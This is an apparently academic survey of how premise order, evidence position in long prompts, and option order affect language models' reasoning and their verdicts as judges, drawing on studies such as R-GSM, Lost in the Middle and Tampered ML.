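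The other problem is to find the probability that Marcus has to hand in his homework. There is a 50 percent chance of a substitute teacher, who won't collect it. If the normal teacher comes, there is a 40 percent chance that the whole class gets an extension, and if it doesn't, a 20 percent chance that Marcus gets one himself. The right answer is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 percent. When the sentence about the substitute was moved later, the model answered 48 percent. It noted that Marcus would hand in nothing if a substitute came, but it never multiplied by the 50 percent chance that the normal teacher comes. Evidently, a model can find and restate a premise without using it in its calculation.

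### How the word problems were chosen

These examples come from R-GSM, a set of 220 school arithmetic problems, each at least five sentences long, paired with versions in which any sentence but the last may have moved. Accuracy was lower on the reordered versions, falling from 94.1 to 85.0 percent for GPT-4-turbo, from 86.4 to 79.5 for PaLM 2-L, from 80.5 to 69.1 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and from 67.3 to 51.8 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

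Chen and colleagues' method of finding new orders inflates these drops. They had a program try one order after another until a model failed, and they used that order if it left the right answer unchanged. R-GSM therefore shows that harmful orders exist for many problems, but not how much harm a random order would do. They also allowed small wording changes to keep the text grammatical, which may have caused a few of the failures.

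Reordering sometimes helped, much as reversing the premises removes some fallacies. The published percentages imply that after reordering, GPT-4-turbo failed 21 problems it had previously solved and solved one it had previously failed. GPT-3.5-turbo failed 52 it had solved and solved 18 it had failed, so 70 of its results changed, although its number of correct answers fell by only 34.

Chen and colleagues examined the problems that GPT-4-turbo solved only in the original order. They attributed 45 percent of the errors to the order of events, and another 15 percent to the text mentioning a quantity before giving the information needed to calculate it. GPT-3.5-turbo, for instance, needed the number of fish to calculate the number of gerbils, but used the number of rabbits because it had just calculated that. This is also a kind of invention, since the model replaced a missing number with one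 it already had.

Sharma, Barman and colleagues (2025) object in *DIMSUM* that order is part of the meaning of such problems. It suggests the sequence of events, as Grice's maxim implies, and can determine what a pronoun refers to. If John picks three apples, Sam picks four and "he" then picks two more, most readers take "he" to be Sam, but they take "he" to be John if the first two sentences are swapped. Chen and colleagues checked by hand that reordering did not change the correct answers, so 290 is still wrong, though the objection helps to explain the mistake.

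To see whether models could recover, Sharma and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B identify how the sentences were related, such as whether one continued the story or gave background to another. With these relations in the prompt, the model solved all the examples that Chen and colleagues had published. This fits the idea that the models misjudged the order of events but could do the calculations. The evidence is weak because there are few examples, and Llama 3.1, a later model, might have solved some of them without help.

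### Taking information in the order given

*The Curse of Verbalization* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests the tendency behind many of these errors more directly. It starts with Befunge, a programming language in which arrows set whether the computer reads a line rightwards or leftwards. GPT-4o predicted the output of short programs best when they ran only from left to right, the order in which the model received the symbols.

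They then had GPT-4o extract the conditions from the solution of each mathematics problem, in the order the solution used them, and rewrite the problem with the conditions in that order or in reverse. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with the solution's order than with the original order. Reversing the conditions usually lowered scores, though by less than using the solution's order raised them, and in two of the settings scores were slightly higher on the reversed problems than on the originals.

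That last result suggests that rewriting a problem may help a little whatever the order, perhaps by making it clearer. So the fairest comparison is between the two versions that GPT-4o rewrote. Listing conditions in the order of the solution also hints at how to proceed, so the gain may show both that models benefit from the hint and that they struggle to put conditions in a useful order themselves.

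DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, showed a weaker pattern. Alignment made it more likely that at least one of several attempts was right, but hardly changed how often most of the attempts were right.

Zhou, Zou and colleagues also measured how closely models stick to the order of the text. They gave 12 models nonsense problems built from made-up words and compared the order of those words in the problem with their order in the response. A score of 0 means the order is the same, and higher scores mean larger departures from it. Mixtral scored 0.43 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 0.79. Across the models, higher scores correlated with better rankings in coding and mathematics, at about 0.87 and 0.85 respectively.

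The researchers conclude that stronger models are more flexible about the order in which they address things. But the score mixes reordering with other things, such as repetition. In the researchers' own example, a response that goes through "abc" as "aabbcc" scores 0.5, although it keeps the order perfectly. Models that write more and return to the same words, which tend to be the stronger ones, will therefore score higher even if they reorder nothing.

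### How much reordering matters in newer models

The *LGMT* tests by Zhou, Li and colleagues include 200 logic problems with reordered premises, each to be answered "true", "false" or "unknown". Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed its answer on 8.5 percent of them, o4-mini on 13.0 percent, GPT-5.2 on 20.0 percent and DeepSeek Reasoner on 21.0 percent. The average across six models was 14.8 percent. So reasoning models were not consistently steadier than the others.

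Adding an irrelevant premise also changed 14.8 percent of answers on average, and repeating a premise changed 15.9 percent, so these changes can't all be attributed to order. Since three quite different disturbances had similar effects, much of the effect may be instability that any change to the prompt would expose. Some of it may be chance, because the temperature of the reasoning models could not be set to zero. A language model also translated the altered problems from logical notation back into English, which may have changed their wording. By comparison, replacing meaningful terms with abstract symbols changed 34.0 percent of answers.

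Jiang and Zhai (2026) measured the missing baseline on a simpler task in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They described a line of people through statements such as "James is in front of Andrew", shuffled the statements, and asked whether one person was in front of another. GPT-4.1's answers agreed 96.4 percent of the time when it received the same prompt twice, and 92.6 percent when the statements were reshuffled between runs. For GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, the figures were 93.7 and 91.1 percent. Reshuffling therefore added 3.8 points of disagreement for GPT-4.1 and 2.6 for GPT-5, but the study was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3.7 points. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for GPT-5.

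Rewording mattered far more. When the researchers kept the order but turned every statement around, so that "James is in front of Andrew" became "Andrew is behind James", GPT-4.1's agreement dropped to 80.2 percent.

Order may still matter for proofs despite this result. Jiang and Zhai always asked about the two people at the ends of the line, who each appear in only one statement. If that statement puts Heather in front of someone, she must be first. A model can use this shortcut without linking statements together, in which case there is no chain of steps for a shuffle to disturb. The puzzles about Alice offered no such shortcut to a valid proof.

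Shuffled reasoning shows a similar contrast. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) scrambled chains of reasoning that models had already written for competition problems. With the words out of order, models still gave the right answer in 62 to 90 percent of cases, compared with less than 3 percent when random words replaced the originals. A finished chain already contains the intermediate results, so a model only has to find the answer in it. Shuffling seems to do more damage when the model still has to derive one result before using the next.

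On lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4, a more recent thinking model, was right 99.9 percent of the time on the original prompts at high reasoning effort. It was right 99.4 percent of the time on versions that were both reshuffled and partly reworded. With 2,048 people, its accuracy fell from 94.0 percent on the original prompts to 65.0 percent on the altered versions. This drop can't be attributed to order, because the statements were also reworded, and in a different pattern from the shorter problems.

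### What the four views can make of these failures

Omission fits the view that order affects only access, because a model that fails to return to a rule should answer that the conclusion cannot be proved, as GPT-3.5-turbo often did. But the control experiment with PaLM 2-L showed that the rules' place in the prompt was not the obstacle. A defender of this view therefore has to say that the model failed to return to a rule at the step that needed it, which is hard to distinguish from a failure of reasoning. As for the first view, failing to prove C from a bad order does not by itself show how the model reached C from a good one.

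Misplacement is easiest to explain on the third view, because it comes from a habit that works for most stories. That explanation doesn't cover the logic puzzles, where the rules don't tell a story and their order has no meaning. Misplacement is a bigger problem for the first view, which implies that a model that answers 240 to the original problem did not base its answer on the lost bills, because a different order would have led it to 290. Yet the number of lost bills affects both answers. The order changes how the model uses the premise rather than whether it uses it, and the argument from order effects doesn't account for that distinction.

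Invention is also awkward for the first view. Its argument starts from a conclusion that changes with the order of the premises, but when a model invents a premise, the conclusion may stay the same while the support for it changes. A model could give the same answers in every order and still reach some of them from premises and others from assumptions. The access view does better if the model asserts B because it can't retrieve "A is true", but not if the model asserts whatever the next rule requires, whether or not it could retrieve the grounds.

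On the fourth view, these two possibilities are different causal routes. It would help to distinguish them if an experiment kept the rules in reverse order but replaced "A is true" with "D is true", so that B no longer follows. A model that had silently derived B should now stop asserting it, while a model that assumes whatever premise a rule requires should still assert it. Chen and colleagues could not make this comparison with their puzzles because every conclusion in them was provable.

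## Does evidence do its work once the model has found it?

The access view is most likely to hold in long prompts, where researchers have tested its three predictions. It predicts that position matters little once the model has found the premise, that repeating the premise restores the conclusion, and that a model treats a missed premise as absent.

The best-known evidence that position matters in long prompts, now dated, comes from *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The study gave models a question and 20 passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8 percent of the questions correctly when that passage came first, 63.2 percent when it came last and 53.8 percent when it came tenth. With no passages, it answered 56.1 percent correctly. If the model had only missed the tenth passage, it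 should have relied on its training and scored about as well as it did with no passages. Its slightly lower score suggests that the other passages, which a search system had picked for their relevance, did some harm.

Two of their other experiments bear on the four views. In one, they shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy was still lower when the passage with the answer was in the middle, so the models were not just trusting the top search result. In the other, they put the question both before and after the material. On a lookup task with 300 random codes, this raised the accuracy of a long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 45.6 percent in the worst position to 100 percent, but it barely changed the effect of position on the Wikipedia questions. Good lookup therefore does not guarantee good answers, although matching a code is easier than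 recognizing a passage that answers a question.

### Separating retrieval from reasoning

Veseli and colleagues measured the two abilities separately by writing a pair of yes-or-no questions about each of 400 short texts. In one text, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states. The reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to infer. The researchers put each text at the beginning, middle or end of a longer input and filled the rest with irrelevant material.

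Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82 percent of the reasoning questions correctly when it had answered the paired retrieval question correctly, and 38 percent when it had not. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 76 and 42 percent. As the access view predicts, reasoning accuracy varied much less with position after successful retrieval, and for some models it was nearly constant.

The remaining unevenness does not necessarily count against the view, because a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by guessing. Suppose a model finds the premise 90 percent of the time when it is at the end and 60 percent when it is in the middle. It reasons correctly 90 percent of the time when it has found the premise, and otherwise guesses on both the retrieval question and the reasoning question. Correct guesses on the retrieval question count as successful retrieval, so among all the cases counted as retrieved,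 the model's reasoning will be about 88 percent accurate at the end and 80 percent in the middle, even though position affected only whether it found the premise.

Another result is harder to explain. When retrieval failed, reasoning accuracy dropped sharply for premises in the middle, although a premise's position should not matter if the model has missed it. One possible explanation is that a model can answer the retrieval question wrongly even when it has found the text. This may often be what happens near the edges, where models find most things, while a wrong answer in the middle may more often mean that the model missed the premise. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

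The result is also harder to interpret because both questions in a pair have the same correct answer. After failed retrieval, Llama-3.3-70B answered only 35 percent of reasoning questions correctly, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A model that answers "no" whenever it cannot find support would show this pattern, since it would get both questions wrong whenever the correct answer was "yes". It would be treating the missing premise as absent, as the access view predicts. But a general tendency to answer "no" would also make the two scores rise and fall together, whether or not the model used the retrieved fact in its reasoning. Pairs with opposite correct answers would help to separate these explanations.

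### When the input fills the context window

Veseli and colleagues also varied how much of each model's context window the input filled. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, and for their six models it ranged from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the input filled no more than half of the window, models did best with the relevant text at the beginning or end. Beyond that point, accuracy for text at the beginning fell to or below the level for text in the middle, while accuracy for text at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best when the relevant text came last and worst when it came first.

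This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found a dip in the middle mostly used inputs of up to 6,000 tokens, while one that used about 100,000 tokens found none. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the dip may be stronger in short inputs because models train mostly on short texts.

The top of the prompt can therefore be a good place for a premise in a short prompt and the worst place in one that fills the context window. This is consistent with the access view, which does not claim that any position is good in itself. But it also means that an experiment at a single prompt length cannot establish which positions give a model access to its premises.

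### Which problem was the model supposed to solve?

The largest position effects come from *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, which moved a whole arithmetic problem from the end of the prompt to the middle. The researchers tested nine models with prompts of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. They filled the rest of each prompt with other arithmetic problems and their worked solutions, other problems left unanswered, or neutral prose from news and Wikipedia. The table gives the change in accuracy from this move, in percentage points, for the longest prompts.

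| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | not reported |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | not reported |

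Each score comes from 50 problems, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 4-point drop is a difference of two problems and could easily be chance, but MiMo-v2-Flash's 88-point drop is too large to be chance. Yet MiMo-v2-Flash did equally well in both positions when neutral prose surrounded the problem, so it had no general difficulty reading the middle of a long prompt.

Unanswered problems caused a larger drop than worked solutions in eight of the nine models, possibly because the models did not know which problem to solve. The paper describes no label or instruction that identifies the target problem. The target is the only problem in the prompt when the other text is neutral prose, and the only one without an answer when that text is worked solutions. But when the prompt is filled with unanswered problems, the target's place at the end may be all that distinguishes it. The researchers acknowledge that interference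 from similar questions might describe their results better than sensitivity to position.

If this explanation is right, moving the target into the middle of unanswered problems changes the task. A different answer would then support the third view, that order can carry information, and would not violate order invariance. A model that correctly solves a problem other than the target may have had full access to the target's premises and no reason to use them.

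The wrong answers at least partly fit this explanation. Among the first five models tested, 76 percent of wrong answers matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem when the target was in the middle, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because many of the answers are small whole numbers. When worked solutions surrounded the target in prompts of 8,000 tokens, all of Qwen's wrong answers matched the answer to the last problem in the prompt.

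But among unanswered problems, only 3 to 5 percent of the wrong answers from Qwen and MiMo-v2-Flash matched the answer to the last problem, so these models were not simply answering whichever question came last. They may have worked through the problems in turn, since conditions with more matches also had more responses that reached the length limit. However, doubling that limit changed accuracy by at most 6 points.

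### What repeating the problem shows

Adding a copy of the target at the end of the prompt restored some or nearly all of the lost accuracy. In 8,000-token prompts containing the filler that had hurt each model most, all nine models scored within 4 points of what they scored when the target appeared only at the end. In 64,000-token prompts with worked solutions as filler, Kimi k2.5, like MiMo-v2-Flash, recovered almost completely, while GLM-4.7-FlashX, like Qwen, recovered only partly and remained 12 points short.

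This seems to confirm the access view's second prediction, but a copy at the end is also in the favoured position and shows the model which problem to solve. Putting two copies in the middle avoids the favoured position. This raised Kimi k2.5's score from 40 to 92 percent and MiMo-v2-Flash's from 22 to 70, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's only from 68 to 72, and Qwen's stayed at 4. A problem that appears twice still stands out from problems that appear once, so the gains might reflect better access or a clearer task.

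A more informative experiment would leave the target problem in the middle, mark it with a star, and tell the model to solve the starred problem. If performance recovered, that would suggest the models had failed because they lacked a cue about what to do. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) offers some indirect support for this explanation. In long conversations, repeating the task description just before the final question improved accuracy, and in some of the earlier failures the response did not address the task at all.

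### Moving only the document

When the question stays at the end, it is clear what the model should answer. In the multi-document test by Li and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst of five positions, averaged across eight models, was 3.1 percentage points in English, 4.0 in Chinese, and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. For GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, the gap was 22 points.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random, while Liu, Lin and colleagues mostly used passages relevant to the question. Random passages make the right one easier to spot, but the 2023 models still did worse with them when the right one was in the middle.

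Part of the 3.1 points may also be chance. The gap between the best and worst positions can never be negative, so random changes in the answers will produce a gap even if position has no effect. Li and colleagues used 500 questions per language. If the correctness of one answer in ten differed at random between any two positions, the expected gap would be about 2.3 points, so GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points could be noise. But most of the models did better at the edges than in the middle, and chance would not favour any particular position, so position probably has a small real effect.

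These results suggest that moving the question accounts for much of the damage reported in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, though its prompts were probably also much longer. They also leave the access view less to explain, since a model that gives the same answer from every position shows no order effect.

### When moving the evidence changes a verdict

Position can still matter a lot when a model has to judge a claim. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether evidence supported or refuted claims from three collections. They placed the evidence at 11 different positions in prompts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and filled the rest with text from the Wikipedia article on llamas.

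On FEVEROUS, a collection of claims with two possible verdicts, Llama-3.1-70B judged 62 percent of claims correctly without evidence and 82 percent with the evidence alone. In prompts of about 8,000 tokens, it judged at least 83 percent correctly when the evidence came at the beginning, but only 64 percent when it came 70 percent of the way through. Moving the evidence therefore changed the verdict on about a fifth of the claims or more.

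The lower score is also close to the model's score without evidence, which is good support for the access view's third prediction.

Missed evidence does not explain the results for claims about climate change so well. Qwen2.5-7B judged 75 percent of these claims correctly without evidence. When the evidence was 80 percent of the way through the prompt, its accuracy ranged from 33 to 44 percent, depending on prompt length. If the model had only missed the evidence, its accuracy should have been about 75 percent, but it was worse than guessing. The published scores imply that the evidence supports only about a quarter of these claims, so the model must have endorsed many claims that it would have rejected without evidence.

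The climate results show that a model given evidence in a long prompt can do worse than one given no evidence, but it's unclear whether the position of the evidence was responsible. The long filler may have caused the drop by itself. To test this, the researchers would need to run the claims with the filler but without the evidence, and they report no such test.

### Premises that a model can recite but not use

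Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence at the beginning, the question at the end and essays in between. In separate runs, they asked models from 2024 either to solve the problem or to recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2 percent lower than with short prompts.

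A defender of the access view can reply that reciting a premise on request shows that the model *can* access it, not that it did so when solving the problem. This reply is harder to make about one response that Du and colleagues print, in which the model repeated the premises as part of its written reasoning. The problem, followed by 25,000 blank spaces, says that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After repeating these premises, the model worked out that x2 equals 100, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and concluded that x3 could not be determined.

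Performance dropped by a similar amount when the evidence came immediately before the question, so distance from the question cannot explain the failures. Du and colleagues conclude that input length itself hurts performance. But the effect varied widely. With 30,000 blank spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic problems and none on sums of three listed numbers.

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes part of this conclusion. Du and colleagues also hid the filler from the models while keeping the evidence equally far from the question, and accuracy still fell. When models had to find a code in a long text, Liu found that hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Hiding text creates a gap that does not occur in the models' training.

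Blank space is also a poor substitute for neutral text. On exam questions, the same model scored 59.1 percent with no filler, 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0 percent with the same amount of blank space. These results weaken the evidence from hidden and blank filler, but not the evidence from the essay experiment, which used ordinary visible text.

Yinuo Liu found that similar statements in a prompt lowered accuracy much more than the prompt's length did. For example, a prompt might say that the secret code of the river is 4821, among other statements of the same form. Small models answered correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens if no other statement gave a code for the river. If at least one did, accuracy fell to between 25 and 52 percent. But a prompt that gives two codes for the river has no single correct answer, so choosing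 the other code is not a failure to find or use the evidence.

Newer models differ in how well they use what they find. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about long documents with charts and other visual material, giving them three pages selected by a search system. When those pages included every page needed, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than when they received only the needed pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25.9 points lower. In 87 percent of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

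A defender of the access view could say that the Gemini models had access to the page but not to the value. But access then becomes a matter of degree, and the more precisely we define it, the less it differs from using the evidence correctly. The view is most convincing where researchers can measure access independently, as in the paired questions of Veseli and colleagues. It explains much of the effect of position in long prompts there, but it does not explain why a model that has just written down the value of x2 fails to add 46 to it.

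## Do a judge's stated reasons survive a swap of the options?

A judge model usually explains its verdict, so swapping the options can test its stated reasons as well as its choice. In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers and, in some studies, can declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on pairs of similar answers, shown in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46 percent and Claude-v1 on 24 percent. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT compared its own answers with another model's, and swapping them changed the result on 66 of 80 questions.

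### Experiments with a planted flaw

A swap reveals most about a judge's reasons when one option really is better, because a good reason for choosing it is then available in both orders. The 1,858 pairs of experiment designs in *Tampered ML* come close to meeting this condition. Ebadian and colleagues took the original designs from papers that leading machine learning conferences had selected for special presentation, then had a language model plan one flaw for each design and edit the design to include it. In about a fifth of the pairs, the edit changes something else along with the factor under test, so nobody could tell which change had produced the result. In others, the edited method uses information it should not have, such as the answers to the test questions. A typical design has about 1,050 words, and the edit changes only about twenty. The judge must write its analysis first, then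 its choice, then whether its confidence is high, medium or low.

Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9 percent of the pairs, and Opus 4.6 on only 43 percent. On 871 pairs, just under 47 percent, Opus 4.6 switched to the other option after the swap, choosing the same position both times even though the original had moved.

These figures describe hard pairs, because the researchers removed pairs that some models solved in both orders. Such a filter can raise a judge's flip rate. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, flips on 30 and is wrong in both orders on 10. Removing the 60 leaves 40 pairs, and the flip rate rises from 30 to 75 percent although the judge has not changed. The real filter was milder for Opus 4.6, which still solved 43 percent of the remaining pairs, but its flip rate on an unfiltered set would probably be lower.

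Some of the planted flaws may not be flaws. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their reviews that 86 percent of the whole set is valid. Among the reviewed pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 all failed to solve in both orders, the share was only 66 percent. Reviewers rejected pairs mostly because they saw the edit as a legitimate alternative, a trade-off or a concern that depended on unstated details. On such a pair, a judge could change its verdict when the order is swapped without either verdict being unreasonable.

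### What the judge wrote when it was right

If Opus 4.6 had preferred the first option regardless of content, its correct verdicts on the 871 pairs would have been luck, and its reasoning might not have identified the flaw. To check this, Ebadian and colleagues gave another model, Opus 4.7, the reasoning behind each correct verdict and a description of the planted flaw. The reasoning counted as naming the flaw only if it identified what the edit changed, what it was changed to, and why the change undermined the experiment. Opus 4.6's reasoning met this standard on 801 of the 871 pairs (92.0 percent). On the other 70, it pointed to the changed element but raised a different objection.

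| Judge | Right in one order only | Share of all pairs | Named the flaw when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 13.9% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14.0% | 90.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23.4% | 92.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 30.3% | 75.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 871 | 46.9% | 92.0% |

The result does not seem to depend on using Opus 4.7 as the auditor. In a sample of 80 cases where Opus 4.7 had found that the flaw was named, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 79 and GPT-5.2 on 73.

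On 801 pairs, or 43 percent of the set, Opus 4.6 correctly explained what was wrong with a design but preferred that design when the options swapped places. This rules out the simplest reason to dismiss its explanations, which is that it picked the first option without noticing the flaw. The explanations are weaker evidence that the flaw determined the choice, because the two designs differ by only about twenty words, and a judge that favoured the original for any cause would have had little else to cite. A useful control would be to tell the model that the original is better and ask it why. If it named the planted flaw about as often as in the audit, the 92 percent figure would show that Opus 4.6 can find the flaw, but not that finding it led to the verdict.

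The judge's reasoning in the other order matters just as much. It may have overlooked the altered passage, noticed it but treated it as unimportant, or counted it in the flawed design's favour. The audit covered only the correct verdicts, so we cannot learn from it how common each of these was. But Ebadian and colleagues read some of the reasoning behind wrong verdicts and report that the judge had often identified the relevant issue, then dismissed the flaw as standard practice, accepted the flawed design's own justification for it, or took extra detail as a sign of rigour.

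The human reviewers sometimes did something similar, seeing the altered words but not what was wrong with them. They compared each pair of designs with every difference in wording highlighted, before they knew which was the original, and preferred the edited version in 73 of the 210 cases. After reading what the flaw was meant to be, they accepted it as real and serious in 46 of those 73. The sample contained a high proportion of difficult pairs, so these numbers are not a fair measure of how well people judge designs.

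### One feature, condemned and praised

Ebadian and colleagues also give an example of a judge contradicting itself. The flawed design excludes certain failures when calculating a win rate. When the original came first, the judge wrote that this exclusion "raises a red flag", but when the flawed design came first, it wrote that the exclusion deals with a problem "perfectly" because it isolates the interaction under study. The researchers list such contradictions among seven recurring kinds of error but give no count. A single pair of responses cannot show that order caused the reversal, since the judge might also have contradicted itself if given the same prompt twice. If order was the cause, how would we interpret the reversal under each of the four views?

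This is the closest parallel so far to the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings, and so the best case for the first view. The judge cites the same exclusion in support of opposite verdicts, so something else, which it doesn't mention, must explain why it reached one rather than the other. But the exclusion may still have been part of the basis for each verdict. If we restored the missing failures to the calculation, the two designs would be the same, and the judge would have nothing to condemn or praise. The exclusion apparently mattered in both orders, but it counted as a fault in one and a merit in the other.

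The access view has more trouble. The judge discusses the exclusion in both orders, so it must have had access to the passage. A defender could reply that in the second order it lacked access to the fact that leaving out failures can distort a win rate. There is some evidence for this. On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in both orders when the prompt told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when it also named the type of flaw, so they evidently had relevant knowledge that they had not applied. But if access includes seeing what a fact counts for or against, it covers most of what a judge is supposed to do. Fischer and Ravizza's theory does not help the defender either, because a person who counts the same fact against a design in one order and in its favour in the other does not recognize reasons in an understandable pattern.

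On the third view, the reversal could come from ordinary comparison. Someone who reads the original first will notice the exclusion as a departure from it. Someone who reads the flawed design first sees the exclusion as part of the plan, along with any rationale for it, and may then see its absence from the original as a gap. Ebadian and colleagues similarly suggest that reading the flawed version first distorts how the model judges the original. They have not tested the idea, but it would explain why judges that were right in only one order were often right when the original came first.

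It would not justify the reversal, because the order of the two designs does not affect which is sounder. Each remark could be partly true if the exclusion has both drawbacks and benefits, and a careful reviewer might make both in a single report. But she would then have to weigh them against each other, and the weights should not depend on which design she read first.

On the fourth view, the answer depends on how the order produced the verdict. The order may have affected how the judge assessed the exclusion, and that assessment may then have led to the verdict. In that case the judge resembles Professor Moody, whose moods influence what he counts as stylish but who does grade essays on their style. Or the order may have settled the verdict first, and the judge then assessed the exclusion to fit it. That would be rationalization, but the written explanation could be identical in both cases.

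In 2023, judges often gave their scores first and explained them afterwards. Wang and colleagues pointed out that such an explanation cannot have supported the scores, since the model had not yet written it. In *Tampered ML* the reasoning comes first, so it can influence the choice. Feng and colleagues found that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without a rationale, which is evidence that writing reasons has some influence. But writing the reasons first does not guarantee that they decide the verdict, because a model may lean towards one option before it writes anything. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can use a judge's internal activity with the options in one order to predict whether its verdict will flip when they are swapped.

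Researchers could test this directly by keeping the order fixed and editing the reasoning. They could take the response that praises the exclusion, replace the praise with the criticism from the other order, and let the model continue from there. If such edits changed the verdict in both orders, the assessment would be part of how the model reaches its verdict. If the verdict still depended only on the order, the assessment would look like a rationalization.

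### When both verdicts are correct

Order can affect a judge even when it doesn't change the verdict. Ebadian and colleagues compared each judge's reported confidence and reasoning length across the two orders, using pairs it got right in both. When the original came second, several judges were less confident and reasoned at greater length. The pattern was strongest in the Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5, and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini reported high confidence on every pair, so only its reasoning length is informative. Higher confidence with the original second was rare, occurring on at most 4.4 percent of pairs for any judge in the comparison. Chance could explain differences on individual pairs, but not confidence that is repeatedly lower in the same order.

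One explanation is that reading the original second makes the model think longer, and that thinking longer makes it less confident. Ebadian and colleagues argue that this cannot be the full explanation, because five of the judges, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also reasoned longer on pairs where their confidence stayed the same. But the judges had only three levels of confidence to choose from, so a judge could become somewhat less sure and still report "high", which weakens the argument.

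A judge can therefore give the same answers in either order but reach them differently. Turri leaves open whether a conclusion can rest on a reason to a greater or lesser degree. If it can, the lower confidence might mean that the verdict depended less on the flaw when the original came second. But it might also mean that the judge first found more to say for the design it had already read, and then relied on the flaw just as much. Comparing what the longer responses discuss would help decide between these explanations.

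Ebadian and colleagues removed the effect of order by having models score designs one at a time, from 0 to 100, three times each, on 1,000 of the pairs. Every model became less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points. The drop was smallest for Opus 4.6, the judge most sensitive to order. Even Opus 5 gave the original the higher average score in only 68.8 percent of pairs. This suggests that position isn't merely disturbing a stable evaluation of each design, since scoring the designs separately should have revealed one.

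The pairs that a model got right by scoring were also only weakly correlated with those it got right by comparing (rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.26). Some of this mismatch must be noise, but it still suggests that a judge forms much of its opinion during the comparison. The order of the options could then affect the opinion itself.

### Which position a judge favours

Judges differ in which position they favour and by how much. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimate this by treating each verdict as the result of a preference and a pull. Let θ be how strongly the judge prefers answer A to answer B on their merits, and β how strongly it is drawn to whichever answer comes first. Then

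log-odds of choosing A over B, with A first = 2θ + 2β,

log-odds of choosing A over B, with A second = 2θ − 2β.

Adding the two lines cancels the pull, and subtracting one from the other cancels the preference. With only one order, we couldn't tell a strong preference from a strong pull.

Zhang and colleagues had three judges compare pairs of summaries. They estimated β at −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a negative value means a bias towards the second summary. If two summaries were equally good and the judge did not call a tie, the odds of it choosing the second would be about 110 to 1 for Haiku, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 5 to 4 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's estimate is compatible with no bias. Haiku chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one.

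The same model can favour different positions in different studies. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but it leaned towards the second in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. The tasks and prompts were different, so a model's position bias may depend on the task. Labels can also matter. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, GPT-4 barely changed, but the share of pairs on which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75 to 11 percent, which suggests that it had been favouring the name "Assistant A".

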